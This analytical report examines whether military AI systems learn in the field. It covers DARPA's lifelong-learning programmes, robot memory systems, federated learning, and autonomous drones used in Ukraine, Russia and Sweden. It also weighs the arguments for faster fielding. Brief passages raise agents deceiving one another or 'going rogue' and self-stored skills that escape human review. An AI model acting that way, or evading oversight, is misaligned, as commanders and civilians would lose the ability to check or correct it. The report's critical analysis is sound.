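Baker and colleagues evaluated DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) programme, announced in 2017 to develop systems that would keep learning while they worked, within safety limits and without forgetting what they had already learned. Five research teams built systems for simulated household robots, drones, road vehicles, open-world exploration and the strategy game StarCraft II. Of the 18 configurations, 13 met the threshold for using an old skill to get a head start on a new task, but only three met the threshold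 for maintaining performance on old tasks.

The household-robot team's results show that a system that learns faster can also forget more. Two versions of the team's system learned to classify furniture and other objects. On a measure of learning speed where 1 matches a model trained on a single task, the faster version scored 3.40 and the slower one 1.61. But the faster version scored lower on backward transfer, the effect of new learning on performance at earlier tasks, with 0.91 against 0.99.

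Stronger protection doesn't always help either. In a driving simulator, another team cut the strength of one protective mechanism to a tenth, and retention of old tasks seemed to improve, although the evidence was borderline. The team had suspected that the mechanism was preserving half-learned skills that interfered with later practice. The weaker setting also roughly halved the measure of learning speed.

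Wu and Huang study federated continual learning, in which machines learn a series of new tasks and combine their updates as they go. A rover can forget what it learned about sand while training on bedrock. In a fleet, repeatedly averaging models from rovers in different terrain can also erode earlier learning, even if each rover trains carefully. Each rover keeps a few old images for replay, but its storage is fixed. If it has room for 300 images, it can keep 100 for each of three terrain types, but only ten for each of thirty.

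Wu and Huang therefore protect the final layers of the network, which classify terrain, more than the earlier ones, which extract general features and need to keep adapting. A separate recovery procedure repairs the model after damage has built up. They scored the models by how well the predicted areas of each terrain overlapped with the real ones. On three sets of Mars images, their method beat the best federated alternative by up to 8.3 percent and ordinary further training by up to 31.7 percent. They also ran the method on physical rovers.

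The rovers learn from images of new terrain in which every pixel has a label. A fleet that can't send its images back would still need a person or a machine to label them on site.

### Adding to a memory

Singh and colleagues protect old skills by freezing the main model and storing everything new in a separate memory. Each entry, which they call a competence capsule, covers one part of a task, such as a grasp. It contains the path of the robot's hand, the positions of key points on the object, and a binary code for the situation. To reuse an entry, the software shifts and rotates the stored path so that the stored key points line up with those in the current scene. An operator supplies the first entries by demonstrating each task once.

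After that, the robot adds entries without an operator. Take a robot that has learned to carry a shield and now has to lift a heavier one:

1. The software counts the bits in which the new situation's code differs from the nearest stored code. Each entry covers codes up to some limit, say 20 bits away. The new case qualifies only if it is just inside that limit, for instance between 15 and 20 bits away.
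2. The frozen model's confidence must also have fallen below a threshold. Together, the two conditions indicate that the case is unusual but still within reach of a known skill.
3. The robot carries out the adapted skill, and its sensors check each phase, such as reaching, grasping and carrying.
4. If every phase passes, the software stores the path as a new entry under the new situation's code. Nothing already in the memory or the main model changes.
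5. Successful reuse strengthens an entry. The software gradually weakens and eventually deletes entries that go unused, and it merges near-duplicates to stay within a fixed memory budget.

The new entry also covers cases similar to it, so the next case can be a little further from the original demonstration. This is still field learning because the robot's behaviour changes, even though the main model is frozen.

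Singh and colleagues tested the system on a robot arm, a four-legged robot, a humanoid, a quadrotor drone and an off-road vehicle. They report its success at three levels:

| What they scored | Before field learning | After field learning |
|---|---|---|
| Single skills, average of five skill families | 74.0% | 87.9% |
| Whole tasks, average of five robots | 65.8% | 68.0% |
| Missions, average of ten | 70.3% | 80.5% |

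Singh and colleagues emphasise the rise of 13.9 points in single skills, but whole tasks improved by only 1.8 to 2.4 points on each robot. This is odd because a task contains two to four skills, so improving each skill should normally improve the task by more. If a task needed three independent skills and each rose from 74.0 to 87.9 percent, the chance of completing all three would rise from 41 to 68 percent. They warn against multiplying the figures in this way because the three levels use different units, but that does not explain the small gain in whole tasks.

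The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the single-skill test. In one passage the robots face conditions they had stored nothing from, and in another they face the same stream of variations they had been learning from, which would be a much easier test. Given this conflict and the lack of confidence intervals, the 13.9 points are best treated as a developer's promising result that others have yet to reproduce.

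Singh and colleagues tested forgetting in a separate simulation, in which a robot arm worked through five environments in turn and was retested on the earlier ones. Backward transfer, the change in performance on earlier environments after learning later ones, averaged −0.5 points for the memory system. It averaged −11.4 points for LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of added values, and reached −18.2 by the fifth environment. LoRA learned more than the memory system in the first two environments but fell behind as the sequence went on.

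A design that puts each new skill in its own slot should forget little. But when the memory is full, the system has to drop an entry, and its rule tends to keep those the robot uses often. A procedure for a rare emergency could disappear because the emergency hasn't happened lately. Singh and colleagues did not retest the physical robots on old tasks after field learning, so nobody knows how much those robots forgot.

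The rule also excludes truly new situations, because a machine with no similar stored skill has nothing to adapt. A robot could learn to carry a heavier shield in this way, but not to disarm an unfamiliar kind of mine. The experiments did not cover learning from failures. Entropy minimisation has a similar weakness, since its safeguards skip the least familiar inputs. These are serious limitations for a force that hopes its machines will adapt to an enemy's new tactics. Singh and colleagues add that their results "do not imply autonomous weapon selection or engagement".

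### Who checks that an attempt succeeded

The memory's reliability depends on the check before each new entry, which software performs without human review. The software compares sensor readings, such as contact, force and stability, with tolerances that it derived from the original demonstration. A new entry inherits its check from the entry it came from. The system also includes a vision-language model that assesses whether a task is progressing, but Singh and colleagues do not use its output to decide what the robot stores.

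Using physical measurements is sensible because a model's confidence in its own work is a poor guide to whether the work is right. The measurements suit physical skills, such as keeping a robot's footing on gravel, better than they suit decisions. In one of the ten missions, the arm cuts a wire to make a bomb safe. Force and position sensors can show that the arm cut the wire cleanly, but not that it cut the right wire. The gap between physical success and a right decision would be wider for a weapon, since a missile that hits a school bus may pass every physical check of a successful strike.

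Singh and colleagues have not measured how often the software stores a failure as a success. They acknowledge that the robot can keep and reuse a wrong entry. Errors might also compound, because each new entry becomes a starting point for later ones. A person could review new entries before the robot relies on them, and separate entries are easier to inspect and delete than changes spread through a network. But this review needs time and a link to the robot, and the system is designed for missions that may have neither.

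### From one learning machine to many

L2M dealt with machines that learned alone. In 2021, DARPA launched Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning, or ShELL, to connect them. According to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI That Can Learn From Others’ Experiences* (2021), each project could receive up to $1 million, with at most $300,000 for a six-month feasibility study and then $700,000 for a year's work on a proof of concept. Teams would send many identical agents into different situations and let each benefit from what the others learned. Machines in ordinary federated learning usually train one model for one task, but each ShELL agent would have its own tasks and be scored on how well it did them.

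*A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu et al., 2024) aims to end the division between training and deployment, with agents that keep learning in use and share what they learn. A group of such agents could survive the loss of some members, and the others could learn from one agent's dangerous mistake without repeating it. The paper assumes that the agents do not try to deceive or undermine one another, which is a large assumption on a battlefield, where an enemy may capture one.

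Deciding what to share is difficult even when no machine sends false information. If a vehicle learns to brake early on ice, sharing that skill helps other vehicles on ice but makes those on dry roads brake sooner than they need to. *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning* (2023) therefore has agents share each skill with information about when it applies.

*OpenKAGE* (2026) tries sharing written lessons instead of changes to a model. Every few days, a merging agent combines the other agents' notes into a common record, and it is instructed to state when each lesson holds and when it fails. Executable skills are shared separately and must arrive unaltered. A person can read the notes, which is an advantage over a list of changed numbers, but the merging agent can still misread or oversimplify them.

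DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme (L2M) is now complete. *Lifelong Learning Machines Workshop* (2021) described an aim of moving L2M's results into "deployed self-learning systems". The agency's most practical work on learning in use has since come from a narrower programme, *Learning Introspective Control* (LINC). LINC lets vehicles, ships and drone swarms revise their control laws, the rules that turn a steering command into movements of a rudder or wheel, when damage or rough conditions change how they handle. By March 2024, DARPA had tested a phone-sized LINC device on Army robots.

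In late 2025, the aerospace company Aurora Flight Sciences and researchers at MIT tested LINC on uncrewed boats. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI Control on USVs* reports that, compared with manual control, the boats recovered from hazards 34 percent faster when the software assisted the operator and 61 percent faster when it guided the boat. They spent 63 percent of the time in the safe operating zone under manual control, 82 percent with assistance and 94 percent with guidance. LINC avoids much of the difficulty of verifying success because it learns how to steer rather than where to go, and a boat can measure whether it is turning as commanded.

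DARPA has also returned to large groups of machines. In April 2026 it published a notice for *DICE*, a programme on teams of AI agents that organise themselves without a central controller. DICE focuses on keeping the agents' behaviour within a commander's intent while they run, including when some agents fail or go rogue. It will test them only in simulation and does not cover developing or deploying autonomous systems in the real world.

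## What have armed forces fielded so far?

LINC's boats and vehicles revised their own control laws in trials. There is no public evidence that any armed force has fielded a weapon that changes its own target-recognition model in action, or a fleet of weapons that trains a shared model. But weapons that choose their own targets have probably killed people, and news coverage of those cases often gives the impression that the weapons were learning.

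The table groups the best-documented systems by the four steps from frozen models to models that learn during a mission. Outsiders can seldom tell the first step from the second, because a replacement model that engineers installed last week behaves in flight like any other frozen model.

| System | Step | What it does alone | Does it change its own model? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-on drones in Ukraine | 1 or 2 | Follow a target that an operator chose | No sign of it | Large-scale use by both sides |
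| Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut, 2024 | 1 or 2 | Found and attacked targets in an area | No sign of it | One drone maker's account |
| Russian Molniya drones, 2026 | 1 or 2 | Picked a final target near a programmed destination | No sign of it | Wreckage and code |
| Swedish ALMA drone, 2026 | 1 or 2 | Ranked several objects and bombed one | No sign of it | Press accounts of one test |
| US Navy's Lionfish | 2 | Surveys under water | No, engineers update it | Pentagon statements |
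| Scaleout's drone and sensor networks | 3 | Would improve a shared model | Planned | Company statement |
| LINC boats, 2025 | 4, but each boat learns alone | Adjust how they steer | Yes | Developers' trial |

### Following a target that a person chose

Russia and Ukraine have used machine vision at scale only in the last stage of an attack, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation. An operator picks the target, and the software then keeps the drone pointed at it, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

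Such software typically compares each new camera frame with a stored image of the target and steers towards the best match. Many trackers update the stored image as the drone approaches, because the target looks larger and more detailed. The update applies to one target on one flight and doesn't change the drone's model of what a truck looks like, though it might still count as field learning under a broad definition.

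*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, notes that American Tomahawk missiles were already comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground in the 1980s. Russia now has drones and missiles that navigate without satellites and lock on to targets automatically. The study also cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of newer weapons that can search for and select targets.

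### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine may have gone further in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist in June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut in "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that the drones searched an area and attacked what they found, with no link to an operator and no video sent back. Piloted drones that flew over later found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

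This account comes only from Kokhanovskyy, who sells drone technology. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially fields no systems of this kind. But what he described appears to break Ukraine's ban on drones making the final choice to attack a person, so it would be an odd story to invent for publicity.

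Even if the account is accurate, it reveals little about the software. The pilots of the other drones could find the dead, but they could not establish how the quadcopters had classified them or what the quadcopters had flown past. Kokhanovskyy said that everything a drone saw would be killed. A drone with that instruction has to distinguish a truck from a bush, but not a Russian from a Ukrainian, because people made the important choice when they decided where to send it.

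Kokhanovskyy's published remarks do not describe any coordination between the ten drones or suggest that the drones learned anything in flight. *Small Wars Journal* calls them a small swarm, but they would not be one if they searched the same ground separately.

The test was apparently not repeated. One academic told New Scientist that it must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better, but the ban would explain equally well why there was no second test.

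It may not have been the first case, either. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel did not establish that a drone had killed anyone without an operator's involvement.

Ukraine has since returned to the idea. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, described tests in Russian-annexed Crimea of AI systems that select their own targets. Nobody had reported deaths from those tests by late August 2026. Other officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

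### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

There is physical evidence for the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone, a small winged Molniya, to fly to a petrol station. Near the station, it selected a final target by itself, probably a propane tank. It failed to get round a building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

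Meduza lists the findings on which the investigators base this. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition on board. The module in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could view the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and code showing which kinds of target it could recognise.

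Sources outside Ukraine support some of this. New York Times reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). But the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so the account of that drone depends on investigators from Ukraine, a party to the war.

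Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* reports that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the chips the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI. A Jetson Orin is a general-purpose computer, which Ukrainian intelligence has also found in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Finding one shows that a weapon can run a recognition model, but not whether the model picks the target or only helps with navigation. A list of target types in the code seems much closer to proof that the model picks the target.

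None of the findings suggests that the model changed in use. The drone recognised its targets from earlier training. Learning in the field would have been almost pointless, because the drone blows itself up when it attacks and has no transmitter to pass on what it learned to other drones.

Engineers may have retrained the model between attacks. Ukraine says Russia had been testing these drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. But drones that send back no video give engineers little to retrain on, so any new training data would have had to come from elsewhere.

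### The Swedish strike test

In January 2026, a small drone flying over a Swedish test range detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The drone was an ALMA from the arms maker BAE Systems, with software from the Swedish company Scaleout.

People still defined the mission, set its limits, pressed the start button and kept a pilot on standby, who was not needed, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026). *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone also relied on a map that people had drawn. To rank vehicles, a drone also needs some measure of value, which has to come from its developers or users.

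Accounts of the radio link seem to conflict. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, describes a small model that needs no outside communications. InternetUA reports a connection throughout the exercise. Both could be right if the model ran entirely on the drone and the connection was there for the standby pilot. In that case, a human was on the loop, and the test showed that the software can choose a target without using a link, but not how the drone would behave if jamming prevented the pilot from stepping in.

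BAE's press release about the winter demonstration, a three-day event with about twenty technology companies, did not mention the strike. One successful attack on a test range also doesn't show how often the drone would choose wrongly. Estimating that rate would require many flights, including some over ranges with no legitimate target.

### Retraining between missions

Many of the changes to military models probably happen on the ground. The US Navy's Lionfish is a small underwater vehicle that surveys the seabed with sonar, for instance to find mines. Seabeds vary a great deal, so a model that works well over sand may misclassify rocks as mines elsewhere. In 2024, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, described tools meant to reduce the time for a software update from months to days.

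Under these plans, engineers retrain Lionfish's model between dives, and Lionfish does not retrain itself. Faster tools would shorten that cycle but would not move Lionfish beyond the second step. The 2024 figure was a development goal, and there is no public evidence of how quickly the Navy now updates Lionfish in service.

Other tools let units do some of this work without sending data back to a developer. Striveworks, an American software company, sells a platform called Chariot on which military users can monitor a model and retrain it when its performance drops. For example, if a drone unit finds that its classifier misses trucks under a new kind of camouflage net, an operator can label a few hundred images of the nets, start a training run on a local computer and load the retrained model before the next flight.

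This also counts as the second step, because a person starts the training and decides whether to use the new version. However, the operator may be much less able than an engineer to notice that the new model has become worse at recognising something else, such as ambulances. A tool can reduce this risk by testing each new version on a fixed set of older images, but only for the kinds of objects in that set.

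Companies also train new models on combat footage from Ukraine. Tom's Hardware reports that Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence technology, has given more than 100 companies access to thermal and ordinary video of aerial targets so that they can train AI to hunt enemy drones. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026), citing the news site DefenseScoop, reports that Enabled Intelligence, a company in Virginia, has added over 500,000 hours of combat drone footage to its library for training military AI.

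The Virginia collection is already labelled, so it is suited to supervised learning, and it is used to train models far from the front. Ukraine's drones supply the recordings but do not learn from them. The best-documented link between combat and learning so far is this kind of pipeline, in which machines collect data, people label it, companies train models on it, and armed forces install those models.

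### Sharing updates between missions

Scaleout, which supplied the software for the Swedish drone, specialises in federated learning, but press accounts describe the drone only as running a trained model, not as learning in flight.

The company does plan to improve models in the field. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* describes the company's partnership with AI Verse, a French company that generates artificial battlefield images. Developers would first train a model on these labelled images. After deployment, machines at different sites would keep improving the model through federated learning.

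The artificial images solve the labelling problem only at the start. Once a drone films real objects, a person or a program has to label those too, unless the drone learns without labels, as Thornton and Jakubisin's simulated radios do. Using the drone's own predictions as labels would risk reinforcing its mistakes, as entropy minimisation does.

Under NATO's DIANA programme for new defence technology, Scaleout also runs FEDAIR, a project that studies federated learning across networks of drones and sensors. Sweden's defence minister, Pål Jonson, has presented the company's platform as an example of AI infrastructure deployed in defence programmes. This does not show that machines are learning in the field, because the platform could be sending them finished models that they never change. Federated learning on weapons is therefore best classed as a plan with serious backing.

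### Swarms in trials and in service

Swarms would suit distributed learning well, since their machines already exchange messages. Most recent Western examples are demonstrations. *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* (Prus, 2026) relays the software company Auterion's announcement that one operator commanded three strike drones, which destroyed three separate targets, at Camp Blanding in Florida on 13 January 2026. US service members conducted the test with live warheads, so it was more realistic than a simulation, but three drones are a very small swarm.

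Two European trials followed. In February, the European Defence Agency spent ten days north of Oslo testing armed ground vehicles in snow and with poor communications. FFI's *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway* (2026) describes a mix of autonomous and remotely operated machines. In March, the Swiss company Destinus and the American company Shield AI finished two months of work in Spain on an interceptor drone that flies with Shield AI's autonomy software. According to Breaking Defense's *Swiss Destinus, Shield AI wrap European drone autonomy test campaign* (2026), the companies had no customers for the combination and hoped the demonstration would attract some.

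Norway may be further ahead. DroneXL's *Norway deploys first operational NATO drone swarm* (2025) describes the country's Valkyrie system as deployed. New Scientist reported in 2021 that the Israeli army had used drone swarms in Gaza that May to locate and attack militants. Neither case shows that the drones learned in the field, because drones with models fixed before deployment can still divide up an area or avoid one another.

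The largest known American effort is Replicator, which the Pentagon announced in August 2023 with the aim of fielding thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years. In 2024 the Pentagon also hired Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to develop software to help large groups of different machines work together. Press reports put the number of machines delivered by the deadline in the hundreds. Responsibility later passed to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Buying many drones does not by itself produce a swarm, and Replicator's published aims did not include drones that retrain themselves.

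Most public evidence about China comes from what its state companies and media choose to show. In 2020, a state-owned electronics group released a video of a truck launching dozens of small attack drones from tubes. The video shows that the drones can take off in quick succession and fly in formation, but viewers can't tell from it which decisions the drones make themselves or whether their models change.

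### Learning during a mission

Some writers attribute more learning to today's weapons than the evidence supports. No one has shown that the drones near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia kept learning after launch. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) asks who is accountable for the deaths in Zaporizhzhia and argues that machine-learning systems "adapt in real time" and show emergent behaviour. The research cited for emergent behaviour is an experiment in which simulated hide-and-seek players discovered new tactics over millions of rounds of training. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce surprises, but it doesn't show that weapons keep learning once they are in use.

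"Adapt" can also mean either changing course during a flight or learning from it. A drone that sees a building ahead and turns left has adapted its route, but if its model is frozen, it will process the same image the same way tomorrow. If the drone learned in the field, today's flight would change its response tomorrow. A frozen model's behaviour can still be hard to predict under distribution shift, when its inputs differ from its training data.

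DARPA's LINC trials are the clearest military example of learning during use, but they concern steering, not choosing targets. Neither these trials nor Singh and colleagues' robot tests put a learning weapon into service.

Armed forces may have secret systems that go further. Electronic warfare is a plausible place to look, since a jammer that adjusts to unfamiliar signals would be useful and its owner would have good reason to hide how it works. Investigators could check captured drones by comparing the values stored in their models after use. If several drones from one batch started with identical models, differences would suggest that the drones had changed their own models, provided that engineers had not installed different versions. Ukraine has recovered unexploded Molniya drones with their computers still inside, so it may already have the hardware for such a comparison.

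## Why do advocates want it fielded faster?

Some military researchers think the gap between fleets that learn in simulations and weapons that don't learn in service is a danger. Shaneman and colleagues see centralised AI as a cause of delay. In a centralised system, machines send their data to a large computing centre, where people combine and prepare it before an algorithm can use it. A distributed system computes at three levels: the large centres, smaller computers near the fighting, and processors on the vehicles and sensors. Shaneman and colleagues expect this to speed up AI drastically, because people no longer have to prepare the data first. They also expect it to save lives and to let commanders confront an enemy with several problems at once.

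Shaneman and colleagues wrote a concept paper, so these expectations are forecasts. George's earlier test of ten simulated agents in a ring offers some support, but those agents learned from digits that people had already labelled, which is much of the preparation Shaneman and colleagues hope to avoid.

The idea also appears in Pentagon planning. In slides from March 2024, the Office of the Assistant Secretary for Critical Technologies (2024) called for AI that needs less central data collection, with "Continuous, Defended, Federated Learning" on machines in the field.

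Suppose an enemy introduces a new camouflage net, and a laboratory needs ten days to respond: two to bring recordings home, five to label them, one to train a new model and two to test it. Distributed learning would save the two days of transport, and learning without labels would save the five days of labelling. Shaneman and colleagues' complaint is about the time spent on transport and labelling, so it doesn't justify dropping the two days of testing. However, the people who prepare data also check it informally. Someone labelling 500 images may notice that a lens was dirty or that every truck was on the same road.

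Officers, officials and companies have added to the argument for faster fielding. Its fullest form has five premises: the battlefield changes faster than laboratories can retrain models, jamming cuts machines off from the people who could help them, the side that adapts faster gains an advantage, rivals will field such systems anyway, and better-adapted machines put fewer soldiers and civilians at risk.

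### Retraining is too slow

Advocates have good evidence that the usual process is slow. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, former Army aviation officer Steckler (2026) contrasts AI's innovation cycles, which run in weeks, with a Pentagon buying process suited to twenty-year weapons programs. Steckler also reports that both sides in Ukraine use inflatable decoys, fake bunkers, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat. Any of these can cause distribution shift.

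American forces also have trouble using the data they collect. In 2024, the manager of Project Linchpin, an Army AI programme, said the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled. A Navy official said warships were saving only a tiny share of what their sensors produced. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a Finnish doctoral dissertation, identifies data as the main constraint on military AI.

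But Ukraine's forces, which have adapted fastest, did so through changes that people made, without needing drones to retrain themselves. Ukraine cut its testing and approval time for uncrewed systems from between one and two years to as little as two weeks. When jamming got worse, its units began connecting drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable.

The case for field learning therefore depends on how fast the enemy adapts, and it is much stronger for jammers than for camouflage nets. If a jammer changes its signal every few seconds, only a system that adjusts itself can keep up. Engineers have time to retrain a model between missions, as the US Navy plans to do with Lionfish, if a new net appears only every few weeks.

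Fast updates can still be checked. If a fleet retrains its model every hour, software could test each new version on stored images within minutes. The machines could also run the new version alongside the old one for a while before letting it control anything, and keep the old one in case they need to go back.

A person could check whether the model has learned the new thing correctly by labelling a small sample of the new images, which takes far less time than labelling all of them. Stored images can't be used for this check. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (2024) proposes research on a related approach, in which people and AI systems plan together as a situation changes. This approach would keep people involved in the adaptation, but only while they have a link to the system.

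### Jamming cuts the links

*AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026), an Atlantic Council report, advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things* (2018) had already argued that battlefield AI must work over intermittent links, because the enemy interferes with communications.

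Ukraine provides the strongest evidence that onboard software helps. A March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which Steckler cites, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though the strikes were still not very precise.

That large improvement is evidence for autonomy, not for field learning. A drone with a frozen model can fly without satellite navigation and follow a target its pilot chose, so it doesn't need to change its model to get through a jammed area.

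Jamming also affects the links that a learning fleet would use to share updates. Short links are harder to jam because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. A drone 200 metres away is 100 times closer than a headquarters 20 kilometres away, so its signal arrives about 10,000 times stronger if both transmit at the same power. Drones might therefore still exchange updates after losing contact with their operators. This is the best argument for distributed learning under jamming, but human supervision would be hardest in those conditions because nobody could see how the model was changing.

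A rule could let a machine that loses contact keep collecting data and working out updates, but bar it from using them until a person or a test had approved them. The machine would lose little of the benefit of learning on a short flight, more on a long mission, and all of it if it never came back.

Ray quotes a Pentagon statement that systems at the front must be "autonomous to execute missions when human oversight is unavailable". That is reasonable for a radio network, which would be useless if it stopped working whenever its supervisor was out of reach. But a weapon that loses its link has other options, such as turning back or attacking only the target its operator had already chosen.

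### The faster side wins

An article from the US military's National Defense University warns that a force that does not adopt machine learning risks losing to more agile enemies. It compares modern armed forces to baseball teams, citing the Oakland A's, who in 2002 used neglected statistics to win as many games as the New York Yankees for a fraction of the cost. But baseball has fixed rules and clear results, whereas an army may not know for months whether a change in tactics helped, and the enemy will try to mislead it.

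Schuety and Will, both US Air Force officers, describe an experiment in *The American Way of Swarm* (2018), their Naval Postgraduate School thesis. They thought existing swarm designs relied too much on perfect communications and on one overworked human controller. They wanted each drone to follow its own simple rules, which together would produce good group behaviour.

They found those rules with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates breeding:

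1. The computer creates 100 sets of rules, chosen almost at random. Each set is a list of numbers that controls how a drone reacts to what is around it.
2. Simulated drones use the rules to defend a base in a wargame. They communicate by leaving marks on a shared map, much as ants leave scent trails.
3. The computer keeps the rules that did best, and combines and alters them to make new sets.
4. It repeats the games with the new sets. The attackers' rules evolve too, with the two sides training in turn.

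After 780,000 games in all, the trained defenders suffered 78 to 82 percent less damage to their base than untrained ones did against the same standard attacker.

The comparison favors the trained swarm, because the untrained drones followed nearly random rules. A better test would have compared the trained swarm with one following rules written by an experienced officer. Schuety and Will also left trials with real drones for later. They trained the swarm before any deployment, so drones using the finished rules in battle would have a frozen model, one that no longer learns. The thesis supports preparing swarms thoroughly in simulation, where people can examine the results, but it has little bearing on whether swarms should keep learning once deployed.

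Recent fighting also shows that speeding up one part of a military operation may not bring much advantage overall. Steckler cites an American intelligence official's figures for the Maven targeting system. It could process fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 after the addition of Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. In the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets. That is about 340 a day, far below 5,000, so target processing probably no longer limited the campaign. Steckler adds that US forces have struggled to achieve good strategic results with the bombing.

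Rapid adaptation can also make a system worse. Self-driving car researchers describe a "seesaw effect", in which fixing one fault creates another. In one case, training on crash data taught cars to swerve so hard that they crashed more often. A fleet that shares every update would spread such a mistake as quickly as an improvement.

### Rivals will field it anyway

American advocates usually want it fielded faster because of China. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, so China's leaders clearly take military AI seriously. But the term covers everything from logistics software to robot submarines.

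An earlier Chinese document, a 2018 position paper for United Nations talks, listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. One was "evolution", meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. Another was that nobody can stop it once it has started. A weapon needs all five to meet the definition, so a learning weapon with an off switch would not qualify. This leaves China room to build one. The paper shows that Chinese officials had thought about weapons that learn, but not that China is making them.

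There is better evidence that China is preparing to attack other countries' AI. Steckler writes that China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt enemy data, exploit weaknesses in algorithms and attack data infrastructure. Distributed learning would help against attacks on infrastructure because there would be no single store of data to destroy. But learning in the field could make data easier to corrupt, because the enemy controls much of what the machines see.

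Russia's drones over Zaporizhzhia appear to choose their own targets, but nothing found in them suggests that they learn. The public record therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that rivals will field autonomous weapons than to the claim that they will field learning ones. If a rival fielded a fleet that learned in action, copying it would make sense only if the fleet worked. Fielding one just because a rival is expected to could start the race that advocates say they are responding to.

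### Fewer people will be hurt

Shaneman and colleagues expect distributed AI to reduce risk and save lives. Part of this is plainly right for soldiers, since a drone can search a building that a soldier would otherwise have to enter. That protection comes from sending a machine instead of a person, so a drone with a frozen model provides it too.

Learning might reduce harm to civilians, for instance if a model that adapts to snow stops mistaking delivery vans for military trucks. But the fleet can't improve in this way without data on its mistakes. A drone that explodes on a van can't report the error, and the other drones may record the attack as a success.

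A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes overall, either. If 4 percent of 100 strikes hit the wrong target, four strikes are mistakes. If better software halves the rate to 2 percent but commanders order 300 strikes because the process is faster, six are.

Rushing equipment into service has also hurt the soldiers it was meant to help. Steckler cites the M-16 rifle, which the US military rushed to Vietnam and which often failed in combat. In the early 2000s, the Army issued body armour that it had not tested. But Steckler also points out that for a country fighting for its survival, fielding a weapon too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early, so these cases don't prove that waiting is safer. Whether speed saves lives depends on how bad the alternative is and how often the new system fails, and nobody has published a failure rate for weapons that learn.

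### From radio signals to targets

Much of the best evidence for distributed learning without labels comes from radios, like the sixteen in Thornton and Jakubisin's simulation. The arguments from speed and jamming are also strongest for radios. Radio signals can change in seconds, a radio receives a great many of them, and most mistakes do little harm. If a radio picks a bad frequency, the message fails and the radio tries another.

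A radio can also often measure its own performance, for instance by counting the messages that arrive, but a weapon's sensors can't confirm that it chose the right target.

Targets are also harder to recognise. Steckler notes that computer vision recognises known types of military equipment reasonably well, but that autonomous drones must also distinguish working vehicles from wrecks, friends from enemies and fighters from civilians. Some of these distinctions depend on what people are doing. For example, a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, even though the uniform and rifle may look the same.

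The same accuracy can also have very different consequences depending on how the output is used. If a classifier were as accurate on vehicles as the one trained with labels was on the simulated radios' signals (95.6 percent), and it monitored a road used by 980 civilian vehicles and 20 military ones, it would correctly flag about 19 of the military vehicles. It would also flag about 43 of the civilian ones (4.4 percent), so more than two-thirds of the vehicles on its list would be civilian. An analyst could remove most of the mistakes, but a weapon that acted on the list directly would mostly attack civilians.

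Success with radio signals is a reason to build radios that learn, but only a weak reason to let weapons learn to select targets. However, if a signal recogniser feeds a target list, a force could introduce field learning into its targeting without changing the weapon.

### US policy puts speed first

The Trump administration has largely accepted the case for speed. Its 2025 AI Action Plan states that the United States must "aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces to remain the leading military power. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force.

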